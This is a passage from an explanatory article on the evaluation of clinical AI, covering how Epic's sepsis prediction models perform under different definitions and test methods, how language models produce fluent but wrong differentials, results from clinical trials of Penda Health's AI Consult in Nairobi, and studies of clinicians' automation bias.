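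Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and his own to the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had thus trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the moment they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

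Healthcare Innovation reported Epic's reply that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have missed even more patients, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

### What remains before a doctor suspects sepsis

Counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis does not rule out leakage, because doctors often act before onset too. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) again used Michigan data in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, covering 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

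They then calculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-offs:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model that had looked very good was therefore no better than guessing. Before the staff had acted, it flagged one in five patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 19 in 20 of its alerts were false.

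The type of order mattered as well. When Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, but it fell only to 0.61 when they removed only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so we would expect this pattern from leakage. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that she and her colleagues suspect some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

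But leakage is probably only part of the explanation, because any model has less data to work with early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in the record when a clinician first acted, and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and other background data, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. Lack of data may therefore account for a good part of the drop.

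The figure of 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's performance. The evaluation used the highest score from each hospitalisation, and patients without sepsis may have had more time to reach a high score. They stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing before anyone suspects sepsis is of little use as an early warning.

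### Other hospitals, and Epic's reply

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, analysed 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 3,180 never triggered an alert. Only 550, or 10%, developed sepsis within six hours after an alert, the period for which Epic recommends using the model. The paper gives a sensitivity of 14.7% because it leaves out patients whose alert fell outside the six hours. The median warning time was 0 minutes, since about half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had begun.

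The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan), describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several diseases at once. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

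*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the Michigan studies from 2021 and 2024 with the nine-hospital study. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, well below Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. The pooled result also rests on less independent evidence than the total of 922,754 patients suggests, because both Michigan studies cover the same hospital in overlapping periods.

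Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the meta-analysis consisted largely of studies of its first-generation models. This is correct, and all three sepsis studies examined first-generation models. The company pointed to its current model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients and which independent researchers have tested at four health systems. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

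### Can inaccurate alerts still help?

Some evidence suggests that Epic's alerts can help patients. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, tested them in its emergency department. Patients whose clinicians could see the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who got the usual care. Even an alert that reveals nothing entirely new may be useful if it prompts a busy doctor to act on a suspicion. In contrast, a study by Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

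Cull and colleagues (2023) reported that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. This figure warrants caution because, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out, Cull's team identified sepsis from billing codes. Alerts and a campaign about sepsis make staff more likely to diagnose mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die one year, and the next year is the same except that staff also record sepsis in 50 patients with mild cases, who all survive. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%, although the alerts have not saved anyone.

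### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted the model beforehand. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model found 60% of the patients with sepsis.

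| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14% on the same patients. The improvement also holds before clinicians suspect anything. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, so any remaining leakage no longer accounts for most of the model's accuracy.

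Most alerts are still false, though, and hospitals differ widely. Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 to find 60% of its cases, while Emory could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Michigan and Oregon, the two systems that contributed only specialist centres, had the lowest AUROCs, as one would expect from the nine-hospital study.

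The last column of the table matters too. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour before the result of a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score, and the researchers left them out. They made up 30% of all patients with sepsis at Michigan. The model found 60% of the rest, so only about 42% of all patients with sepsis there had a usable warning before it began. Some of those left out were presumably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But how soon a patient gets a usable score depends partly on how quickly the hospital draws blood and the laboratory tests it.

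All four systems also showed the alerts to clinicians during the study. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and so can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues point out that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after version 2 arrived, so this effect was probably small. The effect could matter more if developers later retrained a model on such data.

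### 0.86 per hospitalisation, 0.62 per prediction

Version 2 recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so researchers must choose which scores to test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing them, using the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran without alerting clinicians, and the hospitals had not adapted it to their own patients.

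The first method gives each hospitalisation one score. For a patient with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began, and for everyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. This method produced an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. With the second method, the researchers took the patient's recent scores every hour and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

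The results differ partly because of cases like a patient who triggers an alert on Monday evening and develops sepsis on Thursday. The first method ignores Monday's alert because it falls outside the last eight hours. The second counts it as a false alarm, as it would have seemed to the nurse who checked the patient that day. The first method is also lenient because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

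A figure of 0.62 is low compared with other tests of single predictions. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours. One reason for the difference may be that their hospitals had adapted the model. Another is probably that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. High scores and new cases of sepsis both cluster in the first hours. A test that mixes all hours gives the model credit for this pattern, even though nurses already know how long each patient has been there.

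Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the pause can suppress the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital that mutes alerts should test the model with the muting switched on.

The model was also less accurate for the patients at greatest risk. Patients over 69 accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases, yet the AUROC per hospitalisation was 0.75 for them, compared with 0.87 for patients under 34.

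### How the definition changes the score

No single test settles a sepsis diagnosis, and researchers use several definitions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes Epic as saying that Sepsis-3, the international definition behind version 2, did not exist when the company developed its first model. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 against three definitions on the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They had trained the model on the group's records, labeled using Sepsis-3, and did not show its scores to clinicians.

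| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | Median time from arrival to sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The software and the patients were the same in every row. The definitions differ in who has sepsis and when it starts, and the AUROC was higher when the onset was later. This may be because the model had more time and data before onset. SEP-1 also relies on abnormal vital signs and organ function, which the model uses as inputs. A higher AUROC did not make the alerts more reliable. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3 and 6.8% for SEP-1. Fewer than half as many patients met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3. The PPV did not exceed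 50% at any threshold.

A vendor and a hospital can therefore honestly report different figures. This also happened with Version 1. Cull's team found an AUROC of 0.83 using diagnosis codes, and the 2021 Michigan study found 0.63 using stricter criteria.

The choice of patients affects the AUROC as much as the definition of sepsis does. Two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home, few of whom had sepsis. A model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis, and such pairs raise the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom doctors face harder decisions, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

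Dutta and colleagues also looked for leakage and concluded that version 2 did not become significantly less accurate when they excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. Their results support this for antibiotics and blood cultures. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so a doctor's suspicion may still improve the model's accuracy in some patients.

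None of these tests can fully measure how well version 2 finds patients whom doctors overlook. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Someone who died of unrecognised, untreated sepsis would count as not having it, and any alert the model gave for them would count as false.

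## Why do language models give plausible but wrong differentials?

Unlike a sepsis model, an LLM is trained to continue text, and a differential is one of many kinds of text it can produce.

The model receives a prompt containing the question and some information about the patient. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write intermediate steps before the answer, but they generate those steps in the same way.

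This often gives good differentials, because medical writing often links symptoms to diseases. After "fever, cough and crackles in the right lung", "pneumonia" is very likely to follow, and pneumonia is usually the right diagnosis. But for some patients the most likely text is wrong, as it was for the man in the first section who had a blood clot.

Standard medical phrases occur in a huge number of documents, so a language model reproduces them almost perfectly. The facts about one patient occur only in the prompt, sometimes just once in the middle of a long note. The model can therefore get a fact wrong while every phrase is correct, and the fluent wording gives the reader no warning of the error.

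The wording can also hide that the model gave two diagnoses similar probabilities. Suppose that for one patient the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 95% as the next word, and for another patient 50%, with "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung) at 45%. Both answers may read "The most likely diagnosis is pneumonia." *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in software that classifies bone marrow cells. A cell that scores 52% for one type and 48% for another gets the same definite label as a clear-cut case. Gitau argues for calibration, which means that when a model states a confidence of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Checking calibration takes many cases with known diagnoses, so a hospital can do it, but a doctor can't do it from a single answer.

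### Errors that the record can expose

Some wrong answers conflict with the record, so a reader who checks the record can detect them.

The best-known kind is the fabricated finding. Notes about memory problems often include a score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, so a model may generate a score that isn't in the notes. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which GPT-4 fabricated three such scores and LLaMA-2 fabricated 27. A wrong score can make dementia look milder or more severe than it is. Only two of the 11 studies measured how often the models fabricated information.

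Abbreviations can lead to fabricated findings too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's clinicians could ask AI Consult, an LLM tool inside the record system, for comments on their notes. In one case the model misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The reviewers found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 responses (3.4%).

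When a language model loses a negation, it turns a finding into its opposite. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-4's summaries of the notes from 100 real emergency visits in San Francisco. In one summary, GPT-4 reported a positive HINTS exam, which the doctor had recorded as negative. HINTS is a set of eye movement tests for dizzy patients, and a positive result points to a stroke. A model can also lose a hedge, for example by shortening "rule out meningitis" to "meningitis".

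A model can also attach a true fact to the wrong person or the wrong time. It may report "Father had a heart attack at 50" as a heart attack in the patient's own history. In another of the San Francisco summaries, GPT-4 gave the final plan as waiting for laboratory results and advice from psychiatry. That was the plan at a shift handover, and the doctors had since decided that the patient was safe to go home.

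Finding such errors takes time, because a doctor who checks a summary properly has to read the full note it was meant to replace. The original notes had a median length of about 800 words, compared with 235 for GPT-4's summaries. Only 33 of the 100 summaries contained no error, but this was by a strict standard. Sensible follow-up advice counted as a fabrication if it wasn't in the note, and GPT-4's guesses at words the hospital had removed for privacy also counted as errors. Excluding these two types of error, 47 summaries had none.

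### Errors that leave no trace

An omitted diagnosis is hard to notice because everything the model did write can be true. In one of the Kenyan records, the model commented on a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen without suggesting a pregnancy test. Appendicitis often causes such pain, but so can an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can lead to fatal bleeding. To notice the omission, clinicians have to think of the missing diagnosis themselves, and those who have already thought of it have less need to consult the model.

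A model can also fix on the first diagnosis in the prompt, which is just as hard to see. If a physician asks about "a 62-year-old with pneumonia who isn't improving", the model will most likely discuss resistant bacteria and other antibiotics. It is more likely to list a blood clot if the prompt instead describes a 62-year-old with breathlessness, pain in the side and a slight fever. Something similar may have happened with a five-year-old in Kenya who had snored and had a runny nose for a month. The model focused on treating sinusitis and did not suggest enlarged adenoids, which can block the nose.

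*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested were sensitive to the order in which they received the same information. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points and lowered another's on gallbladder inflammation by 5.2 points.

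A clinician can look for this effect by asking the model again with only the symptoms and comparing the two lists. That won't help if the software adds notes containing the wrong diagnosis to the prompt, because LLMs often repeat false statements that appear there.

### Exam cases and real records

Hager and colleagues also showed that early models did badly outside exams. They used the records of 2,400 emergency department patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. On 80 of these patients, with all the test results supplied, doctors made the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, and the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower. Across the full set, the models were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to request examinations and tests themselves, as a doctor does, than when everything was supplied. One model, WizardLM, recognised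 only 24% of high laboratory values as high, even with the normal range given beside each result.

The models tested were Llama 2 and its derivatives, which had passed medical licensing exams. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending the records to GPT-4. The results are now mainly of historical interest, at least as a comparison between models and doctors.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on both kinds of case. The exam-style part included 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of them and ranked it first in 52%. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended (74%) as on older ones (80%), so it probably hadn't just memorised the answers.

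The other part used 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each gave a differential at three points, using the text in the record at that time. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

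| Cases | Model | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of the published puzzles | 89% | – | – |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| The same patients, after the emergency physician's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| The same patients, on admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model did better on the journal's puzzles, which are chosen because they are hard, than on ordinary emergency patients. One likely reason is that a doctor has written up each puzzle carefully and included the facts needed to solve it, while a triage note may contain just a complaint and a few measurements. Brodeur and colleagues warn that results on tidy cases may overstate how well models do with messy data.

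Even so, the model beat both physicians at triage, when the least information was available. This is a clear advance on Hager's results, although o1 didn't have to decide which tests to request, the task that had made the older models perform worse. The model still missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients at triage. If its list for one of those 25 reads as well as the others, the physician can't tell from the text that the model missed the diagnosis. The graders also gave the same score only 54% of the time, so the exact percentages are less reliable than they look.

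The model was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could quickly kill or disable a patient. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of these diagnoses that each list included. The model's median was 92%, but in a quarter of its answers the share was 62% or lower. With only 18 answers from the model, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

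Brodeur and colleagues (2024) posted an earlier version of the study under a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Dropping "superhuman" seems right, since emergency physicians also see and examine the patient, and their main job at triage is to decide who needs care first, not to name the disease. OpenAI has since replaced o1-preview, the model used in most of the experiments, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

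### Grading advice by the harm it could do

A count of correct diagnoses gives a missed cold the same weight as a missed heart attack. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, updated in 2026 with newer models, that grades advice by its possible consequences. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital, for a total of 4,249 actions across all cases.

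Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A model makes an omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and a wrong addition if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. For a simple urinary infection, failing to suggest a urine test would be an omission, and prescribing opioids would be a wrong addition. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme score.

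Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before they answer. Depending on the system, following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools made the fewest errors. When the researchers changed case details that should not affect the advice, every model's score fell, so recent models still have the sensitivity that Hager found in Llama 2.

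For comparison, the researchers also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Doing better than that is a low bar, but refusing to use a model isn't automatically safe, particularly where patients wait months for a specialist.

The large share of omissions partly reflects the scoring. Any short answer scores poorly against a long list of desirable actions, and the grading software often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may well arrange without being told. The benchmark also tests what to do next rather than the differential, but the two are closely linked: when a dangerous disease is missing from the differential, a test is usually missing too.

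*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance. In all six models it tested, omissions had a higher average harm score than wrong additions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.09 for wrong additions and 1.13 for omissions, so a model can avoid nearly all harmful recommendations and still leave out things that matter. The ranking of the models is less reliable, because the grader, Anthropic's Opus, was also one of the six models and had the lowest omission score.

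Wu and colleagues then tested whether a model helps doctors with such cases. In a randomised study, 101 US generalists each wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of the leading models working alone. The chat logs showed that doctors had often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have outscored both their own and the model's, because each side had thought of things that the other had missed. Some of the doctors may have considered the missing items too obvious to write down. (Whether doctors reject bad suggestions is a separate question, which researchers test by giving them wrong advice on purpose.)

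### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health's AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. All the studies below used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Physicians who reviewed the 1,469 records found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). This included 54 unsuitable drug recommendations, 37 omissions of critical diagnoses and 17 wrong diagnoses. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 67 cases, but follow-up found no patient who was worse off as a result.

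The clinicians' own notes raised safety concerns far more often, in 547 of the 1,469 records, and the tool reduced the risk in 118. For example, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The model's output identified anaemia in her blood results, probably from a lack of iron, and the clinician added this to the record. The tool seems to have reduced risk in more records (118) than it added risk to (67). But the difference between these figures doesn't measure the net benefit, because the reviewers were judging possible harm and the cases differed in severity. In 62% of the records, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice.

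The second version ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. When the signal was red, the clinician had to look at the advice before continuing. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

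After a month's trial period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, or one fewer error in every 18 visits. During the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians to act on red signals, the relative drop in diagnostic errors was only 6% and could have been due to chance.

The results warrant caution, partly because OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and helped with the analysis. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was a diagnostic error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. They didn't know which group each visit was in, so their disagreement should make a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than create one. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult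 wrote longer notes, which may make the same diagnosis look better supported.

Staff reported 12 safety incidents, including two deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. AI Consult was running silently and had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. In the group with the tool, a baby with low oxygen levels died. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. In three other cases AI Consult failed to correct a mistake, including a wrong diagnosis of a stomach ulcer in a child. Korom and colleagues found no incident in which its advice created a new danger. These failures were omissions, which people are less likely to report than bad advice.

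The strongest test so far is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), a randomised trial by a more independent team. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed and dying.

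Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result points the other way from the raw percentages probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. If some clinics have higher failure rates than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

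The trial can rule out a large benefit, but not a modest one. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, and their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that effect is real, it would prevent about 2,000 failures a year in a network with 400,000 annual visits.

Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the notes, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult. For instance, if 80% of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, about 87% would be appropriate with it. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of this advice. Unlike in the earlier rollout, they were offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

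Results on written cases had led people to expect more from the trial. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study from Rwanda in which leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. In a clinic, good advice helps only if the clinician follows it and the patient would not have recovered without it. About 98% of the patients in the trial had no treatment failure even without AI.

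Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of finding a disease such as high blood pressure. But the trial counted diagnoses of high blood pressure in adults and malnutrition in young children, two common conditions that are easy to overlook. Although the notes contained better diagnoses overall, AI Consult did not measurably help clinicians find either condition. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked, compared with 5.5% in the other group, a difference that could be chance. The rate of malnutrition diagnoses was similar in both groups.

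## How often do clinicians catch a wrong suggestion?

Hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to notice when diagnostic software is wrong. The Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult changed nothing in most visits. In the first rollout, Agweyu and colleagues counted 552 visits in which clinicians did change something because of its advice, and a third of these involved the differential diagnosis. It is harder to observe in a clinic whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad, because someone has to know the right answer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers know it in advance.

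*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) explains that automation bias, or accepting a computer's suggestion with too little checking, can lead to two kinds of mistake. A clinician makes an error of commission by adopting wrong output, for instance by recording pneumonia because an LLM ranked it first. An error of omission is overlooking a problem that the software didn't flag, as when a nurse looks less closely at a feverish patient because the sepsis model gave no alert.

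Most of the experiments below test errors of commission, in which clinicians follow a wrong suggestion, which are easier to set up. This leaves a gap, because LLM advice more often omits something important than recommends something harmful. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that accuracy fell when an AI system missed a cancer on a scan, so omissions can also mislead clinicians.

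Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. A triage nurse's report of "cough and fever" can anchor a physician just as an AI suggestion can. A clinician who checks an AI suggestion carefully can still reach a conclusion too close to it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured this pull in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. A common measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

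Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight is the 10-point shift divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the AI is about as good as the pathologist and made its estimate independently. But if the true figure is 40%, the pathologist was right at first and the advice moved them halfway to the AI's wrong estimate.

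In the experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing an inaccurate AI estimate. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of the pathologists' changes would probably have happened without the AI, since few people give the same estimate twice, two weeks apart.

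### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, tested how wrong advice affects diagnoses. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

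Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in graded the answers, including the differential, the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

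These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole raw difference of 11.6 points came from the three with wrong advice, a loss of about 23 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong advice presumably lost even more.

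But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. Suppose a physician would score 75% on a case without AI, 85% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice. The trial would show a difference of 20 points, although the wrong advice lowered the score by only 10. The trial therefore doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

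The error rate was also artificial. Physicians who find serious errors in half of the answers may become suspicious, while a clinician who has just read fifty good answers has much less reason to check the next one.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer and being misled by it

A clinician whose diagnosis matches a wrong AI answer may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently. To tell which, researchers need to know what the clinician would have diagnosed without the advice.

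In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists read slides from 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI system and once without it. Half started with the AI and half without. The pathologists' accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it.

The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of these (78%). This match rate is weak evidence of blind trust, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the AI. The pathologist was right alone and wrong with the AI in only the remaining 12.

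But the figure of 12 in 120 makes the pathologists look more resistant than they were, because in most of the 120 readings they didn't have the right answer to begin with. A fairer calculation uses only the readings in which the pathologist was right without the AI. There were at most 39 of these: the 12 in which the pathologist changed to the AI's answer, the 26 that ended in a correct diagnosis and one that ended in some other wrong diagnosis. So when pathologists knew the answer and the AI contradicted them, they gave the AI's answer at least 31% of the time (12 of 39).

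This estimate is rough. If all eight pathologists saw the same AI answers, the 120 readings come from just 15 cases. Some pathologists may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The 81 shared mistakes also matter, even though the AI didn't cause them. An AI system can't correct mistakes that it also makes, and its agreement may make users surer of a wrong diagnosis. Across the whole study, the pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 when they had the AI, and they agreed with one another more often. This is welcome when the AI is right, but if it is wrong, a second opinion from a colleague who has seen the same answer is a weaker check than it appears.

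Pathologists also rejected correct answers. When using the AI, they were wrong in about 8% of readings, or roughly 440. The AI was wrong too in only 94 of these, and made the same kind of error as the pathologist. In the other 340 or so, more than three times as many, the AI was right and the pathologist gave a different answer.

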